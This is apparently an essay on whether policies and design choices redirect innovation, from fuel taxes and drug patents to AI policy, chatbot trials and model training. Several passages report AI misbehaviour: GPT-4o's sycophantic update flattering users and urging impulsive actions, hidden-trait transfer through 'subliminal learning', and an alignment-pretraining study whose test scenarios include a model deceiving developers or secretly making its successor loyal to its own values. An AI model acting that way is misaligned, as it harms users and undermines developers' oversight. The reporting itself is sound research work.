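The theory of directed technical change predicts that higher fuel prices will push car makers towards clean engines, and that firms that have done dirty research will tend to continue it. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested both predictions using data on 3,412 firms and individual patent holders from 1986 to 2005. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they included only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States.

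Car makers sell in many countries, so Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each firm. A firm with two-thirds of its patents in the United States and one-third in Germany got an average of the two countries' fuel prices, weighted by those shares with an adjustment for the size of each economy. They took the shares from patents filed before 1986 so that later research decisions couldn't affect them. When Germany raised its fuel tax, they could see whether firms that depended more on Germany changed their research more.

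They did. The estimates below come from the simplest version of the analysis.

| If this is 10% higher | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price the firm faces | about 10% more | about 6% fewer |
| Firm's own stock of clean patents | 3.1% more | no clear change |
| Firm's own stock of dirty patents | 1.4% more | 5.6% more |
| Other firms' clean patents in the countries where its inventors work | 2.7% more | 0.9% fewer |
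| Other firms' dirty patents in those countries | 1.7% fewer | 1.5% more |

A firm's past therefore influences its research, most strongly in dirty technology. A rough calculation from these estimates gives the share of a policy's effect that survives each year. Aghion and colleagues assumed that old patents lose 20% of their relevance each year, so in a steady state a fifth of a firm's patent stock is new. Suppose a temporary policy leaves a firm with 10% more clean patents than it would otherwise have had. A year after the policy ends, the old stock contributes 8 points of the difference and the new patents contribute 0.2 × 3.1, or about 0.6. The firm is then 8.6% ahead, so the yearly surviving share is 0.86.

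At that rate, 22% of the difference remains after ten years, compared with 11% if the firm's past had no influence. For dirty patents, the yearly share is 0.91, and 40% remains after ten years. If the policy had raised every firm's clean stock, the influence of firms on their neighbours would bring the yearly share for clean patents to about 0.91 as well. These figures depend heavily on the assumed 20%, and they leave out anything that affected all firms at once, such as a worldwide fall in battery prices. Still, all the yearly shares are below 1, so on these estimates an early push wears off slowly rather than growing by itself as in the models of lock-in.

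Public spending on research into efficient transport had no detectable effect on clean patents, which surprised Aghion and colleagues because theory recommends such subsidies. The estimate is fairly precise, with a margin of error that allows at most about 0.4% more clean patents for 10% more spending. Their estimate for emission standards is not statistically significant either, but it is so imprecise that tightening them by one step on a five-point scale could mean anything from a quarter fewer clean patents to a third more.

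Patent counts also don't measure how many people drive clean cars. By 2005, firms worldwide filed 60% as many clean patents as dirty ones, up from 10% in the 1980s, yet hardly anyone drove an electric car. Because the study compares firms with each other in the same year, it measures how much more the exposed firms shifted than the rest, not how far fuel taxes moved the whole industry.

### Redirection by accident

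Governments raise fuel taxes partly to change behaviour, but they can also redirect research without meaning to. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this in cancer drugs in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015). A company usually has to show that a new drug keeps patients alive longer. This can be shown quickly for late-stage cancer, because most patients die soon, but it can take many years for early-stage cancer or prevention.

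Companies normally file for a patent on a drug before its trials begin, and the patent lasts for a fixed term. If the term is twenty years, a drug that needs five years of trials has fifteen years of protected sales, while a drug that needs fifteen years of trials has only five. Some countries extend patents to make up for part of the lost time, but long trials still shorten the period of protected sales. Managers or investors who put little weight on distant profits will add to the bias against drugs that need long trials.

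Budish and colleagues found that private research is skewed away from long projects. Williams told the trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist that drugs that take a short time to complete get more investment than drugs that take longer.

One objection is that early-stage cancer may be harder to treat, in which case companies would avoid it even if trials were short. Data on blood cancers help to test this. Regulators have often accepted earlier signs of success for these cancers, such as changes in blood counts, in place of survival, so companies can run shorter trials even on patients who live for a long time. The comparison is imperfect because blood cancers also differ from other cancers in ways unrelated to trials. Budish and colleagues discuss wider use of such early measures as a remedy, along with targeted subsidies and changes to patent design.

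If they are right, a detail of patent law has for decades influenced which patients get new drugs, though no legislator chose that result. The detail is a good example of a forcing because it acts on every company all the time. The finding also suggests that repealing an old rule could redirect research as much as passing a new one.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, also had side effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but Janssen and colleagues argue that the loss of new apps matters more, because nobody can predict which ones will become popular.

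The law applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer lived, so there was no large group of unaffected apps for comparison. This makes it hard to separate the law's effects from those of other changes in the store, including Google's own removal of poor-quality apps. The results also concern the number of apps more than their kind. A fall in new apps could mean fewer apps that rely on personal data, which was partly the law's aim, or fewer apps of every kind.

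### Government support for AI research

Some of the most direct evidence on AI comes from facial recognition in China. *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) examines firms that won contracts from Chinese public security agencies. A firm that works for the police can train its software on surveillance video, and some agencies have far more cameras than others. The study compares firms before and after they won a contract, and compares contracts from agencies with many cameras to those from agencies with few. Contracts that came with more data led firms to develop substantially more software for both commercial customers and the state.

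This comparison is better than asking whether firms with contracts did well, since the police may pick the best firms. But the agencies with the most cameras may have attracted the most promising firms, or their cities may have been good places to sell software. If the result is right, the state changed a commercial industry by buying things for its own purposes. The effect came largely through data, which a firm can reuse for other customers, so a contract with one police force could influence products that other people buy.

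*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, a working paper that Liu, Moshirian and colleagues presented at conferences in 2025, covers national AI policies in 42 countries and about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019. The researchers treated an inventor as affected from the year of her country's first national AI policy, and compared the change in her patents with the change among inventors in countries that had no such policy yet.

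A patent counted as novel if its text did not closely resemble that of any other patent filed in the same year. After a policy began, the novel share of an inventor's patents rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11% of its usual level. The number of patents fell by about 9% relative to inventors elsewhere, and average citations fell by about 30%. Both groups were filing more patents each year, but inventors in countries with a policy increased their output more slowly.

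Liu and colleagues interpret this as a move towards riskier research. Novel patents were about 30% more likely than others to receive no citations, but about twice as likely to be among the most cited 0.1%. Many of the governments had said they wanted to fund risky projects that companies would avoid. Patents outside AI showed no significant change, which suggests the result doesn't just reflect a general slowdown in those countries.

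A change in filing habits could also explain the increase in novel patents. Companies often file several similar patents around one invention. If they filed fewer near-duplicates after a policy began, the total would fall and more of the remaining patents would have no close match, even if nobody's research had become bolder. The lower citation counts would need a separate explanation. Liu and colleagues checked their measure by showing that novel patents have riskier outcomes, but that doesn't show why there were more novel patents.

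The long-run results need even more caution. Liu and colleagues report that eight years after a policy, highly cited patents had recovered and risen above the comparison group, although total patents had not fully recovered. Their patent data end in 2019, so only a country whose first policy dates from 2011 can have an eighth year of data. They count the American National Robotics Initiative of 2011 as the first major national AI policy in their analysis. The eighth-year result may therefore describe almost only the United States, in a decade when American companies were investing heavily in AI for their own reasons.

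Results also varied by country. Novelty and the number of patents both fell in several European countries, and Liu and colleagues think this could be because those countries' policies relied more on regulation and ethical guidance. This hypothesis concerns only a handful of countries, which also differed in many other ways, including how much venture capital their firms could raise.

An earlier version of the paper opened with the fall in productivity and attributed it partly to governments' imperfect choice of projects. The newer version opens with the rise in novelty. The main estimates have the same sign in both, so supporters of AI subsidies could cite the newer version and opponents the earlier one.

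The patents in this study predate ChatGPT and the large language models that now dominate the industry. Patents are also a questionable guide to AI research. Moser (2012) found that inventors had not patented 89% of the British exhibits in 1851, and that they relied on patents mostly where secrecy couldn't stop rivals from easily copying a product. AI developers publish some of their best ideas without patenting them and keep others secret.

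### From one sector to the whole trajectory

Together, these studies are strong evidence that policy affects innovation. Inventors responded to patent protection, fuel prices and government data, usually within a few years. But each study compares some inventors with others, and the groups can differ even if the overall direction of innovation stays the same. For example, a subsidy in one country may attract researchers who would have done similar work in another. The comparison can also understate how much changed if ideas spread from the firms that faced a policy to the firms that didn't, because the two groups will then look alike.

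Most of the studies also do not follow inventors after a government withdraws the policy, so they cannot measure whether its effect lasts. The Dutch repeal of patent law is an exception. Within seven years, Dutch exhibits had come to emphasize food, like those of other countries without patents. This is evidence from only one country, but it suggests that patent law influenced Dutch inventors only while it was in force.

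### Should governments favour AI that helps workers?

The most prominent proposals for applying such policies to AI come from Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a 2023 memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, they argued that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into tools that make workers more capable. They wanted governments to tax hiring and purchases of machines and software at more equal rates, since American tax law favours machines. They also proposed public funding for AI that complements workers, limits on surveillance at work, and a centre of expertise to advise public agencies on which AI to buy.

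In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, written for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a progressive British think tank, Powell and Jung (2026) make a similar case to European governments. They want governments to use their own purchases to draw developers towards valuable uses, to reward employers who use AI to assist staff rather than replace them, and to invest in several kinds of AI so that Europe doesn't get locked into one. They report that 85% of the AI applications in their institute's earlier research were aimed at general improvements to business processes, and 15% at specific problems in particular sectors.

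That split doesn't show the market has gone wrong. A tool that drafts emails for every industry may be worth more than fifteen specialised ones, and Powell and Jung accept that market forces will fill some of the gaps. Their case is stronger for public goods such as preventing illness, where the people who benefit are often not the ones who would pay for the AI.

The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* that policymakers can't know which technologies to discourage. Supporters of steering often point to "so-so" technologies, which displace workers without raising productivity enough to create jobs elsewhere. Self-checkout is the usual example, because customers do the cashier's work and the shop saves little. To identify a so-so technology in advance, an official would have to predict whether it will replace workers or assist them, how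 much it will raise productivity, how it will affect jobs at other firms, and which later inventions will depend on it.

Whether a tool replaces or assists workers may depend on how they use it. As EIG points out, an employee can use an AI tool to polish her marketing material or to produce it from scratch. The tool assists her in the first case and does her task in the second. A tax on "replacement AI" would have to distinguish between these uses, even though the developer sells the same product for both.

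EIG also cites the automatic telephone switch, which put many women out of work as operators. Those who found new jobs tended to earn less. But younger women found work in other sectors, and the automatic switch led to the digital switches that modern telecommunications depend on. EIG concludes that governments should help displaced workers and leave the technology alone.

The example is a stronger argument for helping the operators than for leaving the technology alone. We know what the automatic switch led to, but not what engineers would have built if telephone companies had adopted it ten years later. We are similarly ignorant about the present course of AI. Tax law, public research budgets and military contracts already influence that course, so it isn't a neutral baseline. EIG accepts that government grants helped create the internet and GPS, but replies that officials awarding grants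 don't try to predict the effect on jobs.

EIG's objection is much stronger against product bans than against fuel taxes. To ban particular products, a regulator needs to make all the predictions on EIG's list. A government can raise the price of fuel without knowing whether batteries or hydrogen will win, and car makers in Aghion and colleagues' study moved towards clean engines when fuel prices rose. Equal taxes on labour and machines would work in a similar way. But a fuel tax falls on something that is easy to measure and directly causes the harm. The replacement of workers can't be measured like that, and a general tax on software would also fall on tools that assist them. Equalising the taxes is therefore easier to defend as a way to remove a bias than as a precise way to choose between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them.

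EIG also worries that large AI companies would shape the rules. They understand the technology better than regulators do, and vague goals such as "pro-worker AI" give them room to argue for requirements that smaller rivals can't meet. The risk is greatest for licences and product standards. A broad tax leaves less to negotiate, although companies lobby over taxes too.

The size of a government's market may limit what it can do alone. Suppose a country accounts for 10% of an AI developer's market and makes assistive tools 20% more attractive relative to replacements. Averaged across all the developer's markets, as Aghion and colleagues averaged fuel prices, the change is only about 2%. If the developer responded as strongly as car makers did to fuel prices, which nobody has tested, it would do about 2% more research on assistive tools. If countries making up 60% of the market adopted the same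 policy, the increase could be about 11%. These numbers make it plausible that a single constituency will struggle to change AI's path, as Lundblad claims, and that several could change it together, a possibility he left open.

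## Experiments on whether design choices persist

Unlike economists, who have to study policies as they find them, experimenters can assign designs at random. In at least one case, they have also run the same history several times to see whether the outcome changes. But finding that a trait lasts does not show that it changes AI's direction. A user may keep a habit picked up from a chatbot, or a model may keep a preference picked up in training, while the next generation of systems develops as it would have anyway.

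### A music market with eight histories

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most of the visitors came from a site for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

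The worlds had the same songs and the same mix of people, so their charts should have differed only by chance unless visitors influenced one another. To measure how much difference chance alone would produce, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the people who couldn't see the counts into two random halves and compared the halves. On average, a song's market share differed more between worlds than between halves. The differences between worlds were larger in a second experiment, in which the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

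Quality limited how far the worlds could diverge. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see the counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose alone, with popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. Nobody could have predicted which songs would become hits, but anyone who had seen a few of the worlds could have predicted that the next one would also have bigger hits. In Lundblad's terms, the particular hits were weather and the inequality was climate. The people who ran the website changed that climate in every world by showing download counts, a standing rule that applied to every visitor.

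In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts deliberately inverted the songs' popularity ranking and showed the false version to some of their 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The ranking as a whole didn't stay inverted, partly because the best songs climbed back. This roughly matches Arthur's model of increasing returns, in which a lead protects a product only from rivals that aren't much better.

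A music market is still weak evidence about AI. Each visitor came once, downloading a song committed her to nothing, and bands could not respond to the chart by releasing better songs. AI companies, by contrast, replace their products within months, copy one another and cut prices to win customers back. The experiment covers only one generation of products, so it can show that early popularity influences which of several similar products wins, but not whether the winner's successors would differ from the loser's. However, Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and the press add to it.

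### What a chatbot's design does to its users

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the largest trials of chatbot design, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, which made nine combinations.

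The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the main outcomes, which included loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and the trial can't rule that out because it didn't randomize the amount of use. With about 330 people per voice or topic, it could also have missed small effects.

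Another outcome in the same trial did change, namely whom participants would choose to talk to about personal matters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that their preferences moved towards AI and away from people over the 28 days, but only if their conversations had turned personal.

Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which participants spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The shift occurred even among people who had originally asked for the other kind of partner. Shi and colleagues call such choices path-dependent, which is a fair description of one person's next choice. But they asked about that choice immediately after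 the conversation in the short experiments and at the end of the month in the trial, so neither survey shows how long the preference lasts once people stop talking to the AI.

One trial followed people after its intervention ended. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and others for one day, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and some of its members said they asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

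The measured effect grew after its cause had ended, which would put the surviving share above 1. But only 442 people answered the later survey, including 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group, so dropout may have distorted the comparison. The two-week group also reported still using AI less, although the usage logs that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The trial compared using AI with hardly using it, so it can't show whether a different AI design would have had the same effect.

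Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested design more directly by adjusting the internal activity of one open-weight model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had fallen to 4 points.

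One effect of the warmer design mostly wore off within a month, but attachment did not. People who talked to the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and their sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

The researchers also had another AI model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user. The average rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. This is the only result in these trials about the direction of AI products rather than the state of their users. It doesn't show why the industry moved in that direction.

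Users' tastes may be part of the reason. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. About 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

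In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. A company that makes its chatbot blunter for its users' sake may lose some of them to a competitor. In that case, demand for agreement would act as a forcing. But Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that companies would measure a weaker demand for friendliness if they asked people after a month instead of after one conversation.

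### Traits that pass from one model to another

A design choice could also reach later systems without going through users or markets, because developers often train one model on the output of another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a strange consequence of this, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

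1. The researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researcher throws away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining numbers.
5. The researcher asks the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this generally works only if both models started from the same parameters. A little mathematics shows why. Suppose teacher and student begin as identical copies, and further training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ, a list with one entry per parameter. Let *J* be a table that shows how much each output changes when each parameter changes. On any given task, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step that brings the student's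 outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *J*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it points the same way as the teacher's own change:

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore can't move the student away from the change that gave the teacher its other habits, even if those habits are unrelated to numbers. If the two models started from different parameters, each has its own table *J*, so the right-hand side is no longer a sum of squares and the step could point in any direction. The argument covers one small step and guarantees only its rough direction, so it doesn't show how strongly the student will come to love cats.

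Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in the open-weight models they tested. It depended on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect weakened when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on whether training and testing used the same opening instruction, which tells the model who it is. In one case, 98% of a student's answers mentioned wolves when the instruction was the same, but only 1% did when it was different. They couldn't check OpenAI's models, for which Cloud and colleagues had reported reliable effects, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training service.

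A trait that disappears when the instructions change is unlikely to steer an industry. A company that starts its next model from fresh random parameters also removes the shared starting point. That condition is easier to meet among variants of a single open-weight model, so an accidental trait might spread more easily among them than from one company to another. Models can also pick up traits by training on answers that openly express them.

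### Writing about AI as training data

Design choices could pass from one generation of models to the next through public text, even if the models have no shared starting point. Language models first learn from huge amounts of general text (pretraining), and the developer then trains them to behave as assistants (post-training). The general text includes fiction, news and research papers about how AI behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects the models that learn from it.

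Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced temptations such as deceiving their developers. The AIs gave in to temptation in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, a model designing its successor could make it follow the developer's specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

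| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices in scenarios the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. When an opening instruction told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the one trained on ordinary text 34%. The gap fell from 36 points before post-training to 25 after it, so about 70% of it remained, although the change of instruction may account for part of the drop.

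The effect of the bad examples, by contrast, seems to have reversed. After post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If *s* is positive, the surviving-share formula allows an early influence to fade but not to reverse.

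The experiment also included a model that received the good documents only in the last 1% of pretraining. After post-training without the special instruction, that model chose the misaligned action about 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that received such documents throughout. A developer can therefore apply the method to a nearly finished model with little extra training. The result also suggests that whoever trains the next model could override an earlier developer's choice as easily. A trait that lasts through one model's training will change the direction of AI only if later developers keep adding similar documents, or if the documents become part of the text that all developers train on.

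The comparison between the two models without invented documents is more relevant to company conduct. Existing writing about AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points in one group of scenarios and 18 in the other, and any company that trains on similar web text would pick up some of this effect by default. If today's AI products behave badly and people write about it, later models from other companies may learn from the accounts. Technological weather could plausibly affect the climate this way, though one company's scandals would make up a tiny part of the training text.

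The experiment has considerable limits. The models were far behind the frontier, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. They also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use heavily, which might erase more of the difference.

### Models that resemble one another

If companies' choices matter little, their models should become alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that they already are, at least on open-ended requests. In its best-known example, a large collection of answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters.

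Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested the claim of two clusters in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They plotted the answers, grouped them by several methods and labelled what each answer compared time to. Every method contradicted the claim. They also objected to the baseline of answers to unrelated prompts, because two people's poems about time will resemble each other more than a poem resembles a recipe, even if neither poet has read the other. They found that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, but some remained. They do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

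They did show that users can reliably get more varied answers by changing the prompt. This suggests that some of the similarity comes from the models' default behaviour, not from limits on what they can write. A later developer could change a default quite easily, unless customers prefer it.

Other researchers look inside models at their representations, the long lists of numbers into which models turn the words or pictures they process. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models grow, their representations become more alike, even if one model learned from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and suggested that the models are approaching the same statistical picture of the world.

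Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by measuring how similar two models look by chance. They shuffled the items so that, for example, one model's numbers for "dog" were paired with the other's for "bridge", then measured the similarity again. According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared once they corrected for chance. Larger models were still increasingly similar in which items they placed close together, such as "dog" and "wolf", but not in how far apart they placed those items.

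*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found that they could have similar representations but reason differently. Untrained models with random parameters were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.86 against 0.61 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the models' common architecture and that training makes them less alike. The first conclusion seems sound, but the second is less certain because the score's tendency to rise with model size largely vanished in Gröger and colleagues' test.

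The agreement about neighbours is some evidence that the world itself pushes models in a common direction. But these models were built with similar web text and architectures, and some may have learned from others' answers. Their resemblance could therefore have a common origin, as with Bell and Gray's telephones. Better evidence would come from developers who had shared neither data nor methods, like the Americas and the Old World before 1492. This kind of convergence also concerns only the form of AI systems, not their control or use.

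### How much single inventions contribute

Experimenters can also remove one invention from the recipe for an AI model and measure how much worse the recipe becomes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) did this for training efficiency, the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Most of the inventions it tested saved little computation. Together these reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than ten, and made up roughly 10% of the total improvement at the scale of training common in 2023.

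Two changes accounted for 88% of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The first was the move to the transformer from LSTMs, an older design that works through text one word at a time. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended a balance that made models too large for their training text. This influential mistake lasted about two years, until researchers at DeepMind, a rival, corrected it in 2022.

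The 88% is a share of the logarithm of the gain, because savings multiply. If the total gain were a thousandfold, the transformer and the new balance would together supply a factor of about 440, and everything else a factor of about 2.3. Both changes save more computation as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on small models and extended the trends to larger ones, so the percentage depends heavily on whether those trends continue. It also depends on the starting point, since a comparison that began with transformers would count none of the gain from adopting them.

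Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the transformer's inventors were hard to replace. Removing an idea shows how much worse the results are without it, but not how long other researchers would have taken to find it or something equally good. The experiments do undermine the simple view that progress comes from hundreds of small ideas. Keeping a minor trick secret probably affects efficiency very little, but a company that withholds a major idea could affect it a great deal until someone else has the same idea.

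*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula to show what it means for inventions to favour large scale. Let *T* be the computation available for training, *A* the quality of the methods and *C* the resulting capability, all in arbitrary units:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* at 10, improving the quality of the methods from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the developer lacks the computation to use the better methods. If *T* then rises to 20, capability reaches 400 with methods of quality 1,000 but only 200 with methods of quality 10. Gundlach and colleagues reach a related conclusion about control, that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than small ones.

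The paper also raises the possibility that the methods favour scale *because* developers were scaling up. Researchers who expect more computing power every year have good reason to look for ideas that exploit it. In that case, the tilt towards giant models partly reflects which ideas researchers looked for, and a long chip shortage might have led them to better methods for small models instead.

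## What rules and public pressure have changed in AI products

An experiment on a chatbot leaves out the regulators, lawyers, journalists and angry customers who put pressure on AI companies. To learn what that pressure achieves, researchers have to follow real products and see whether a change at one company is copied by others, whether it survives that company's next model, and whether users switch to another product.

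News reports often fail to distinguish between a rule, a changed product and a changed outcome. A rule gives a company a duty. A changed product is something its users can notice, such as a missing feature. A changed outcome is a difference in users' lives, such as less loneliness, and neither a rule nor a changed product guarantees it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing so much of it to train its models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after letting Europeans object to the use of their data in training and requiring Italians to confirm their age. OpenAI also gave users everywhere a setting that keeps their conversations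 out of training.

The age check changed little, because a child could lie about their age. The training setting was more durable because it belongs to the user's account, so OpenAI could replace the model without removing the setting. Other companies also faced some of this pressure. After Ireland's data protection regulator asked questions about privacy, Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the European Union until July 2023.

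Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of Italy's ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release software, but they then recovered. The study found no effect on Italians who listed no organisation.

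A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and, unlike the earlier version, found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing beginners down. After they corrected for testing many outcomes, the result for accepted changes held up well, but the result for activity weakened.

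*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same ban, estimates that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. The three estimates use different samples and measures of output, and the first working week of the ban ran into the Easter holiday. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't cover. These studies don't justify concluding that bans on AI either help or harm programmers.

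The evidence on workarounds is more consistent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index of search interest on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymising network, rose by about 9%. Many Italians were evidently trying to get back to ChatGPT, though searching for a VPN isn't the same as using one. *Beyond Code* found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once the ban ended.

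The order changed the product within days and led to at least one lasting setting. It limited what Italians could do with AI only partly and for a short time. In December 2024 the authority also fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

### The flattering update and the model people wanted back

Users can change a product without a regulator's help. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

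GPT‑4o became sycophantic partly because OpenAI had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings when it trained the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust ChatGPT's personality. The first promise matters more for later systems, because a change in how OpenAI collects feedback affects every model it trains from then on, while withdrawing a bad update removes only one mistake. The change in feedback is therefore closer to a climate forcing. Outsiders can't see the training process, so they have to judge the promise by the models that follow.

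OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. The company reported that the share of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to elicit flattery had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. By its own test, the change carried over from the model that prompted it to the next one.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend or a writing partner. Within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. If we assume, for illustration, that 300 million people use ChatGPT daily, 0.1% is 300,000 people.

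The April protest was against too much flattery, and the August protest was partly in support of a model whose warmth its users had come to rely on. A company that follows public pressure can therefore go back and forth. Some of this pressure comes from consumer demand, since a small majority in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

The August protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. Users couldn't keep it longer because they could use it only through OpenAI's service. If OpenAI had published the weights, enthusiasts could have kept running GPT-4o for as long as they could pay for the computers.

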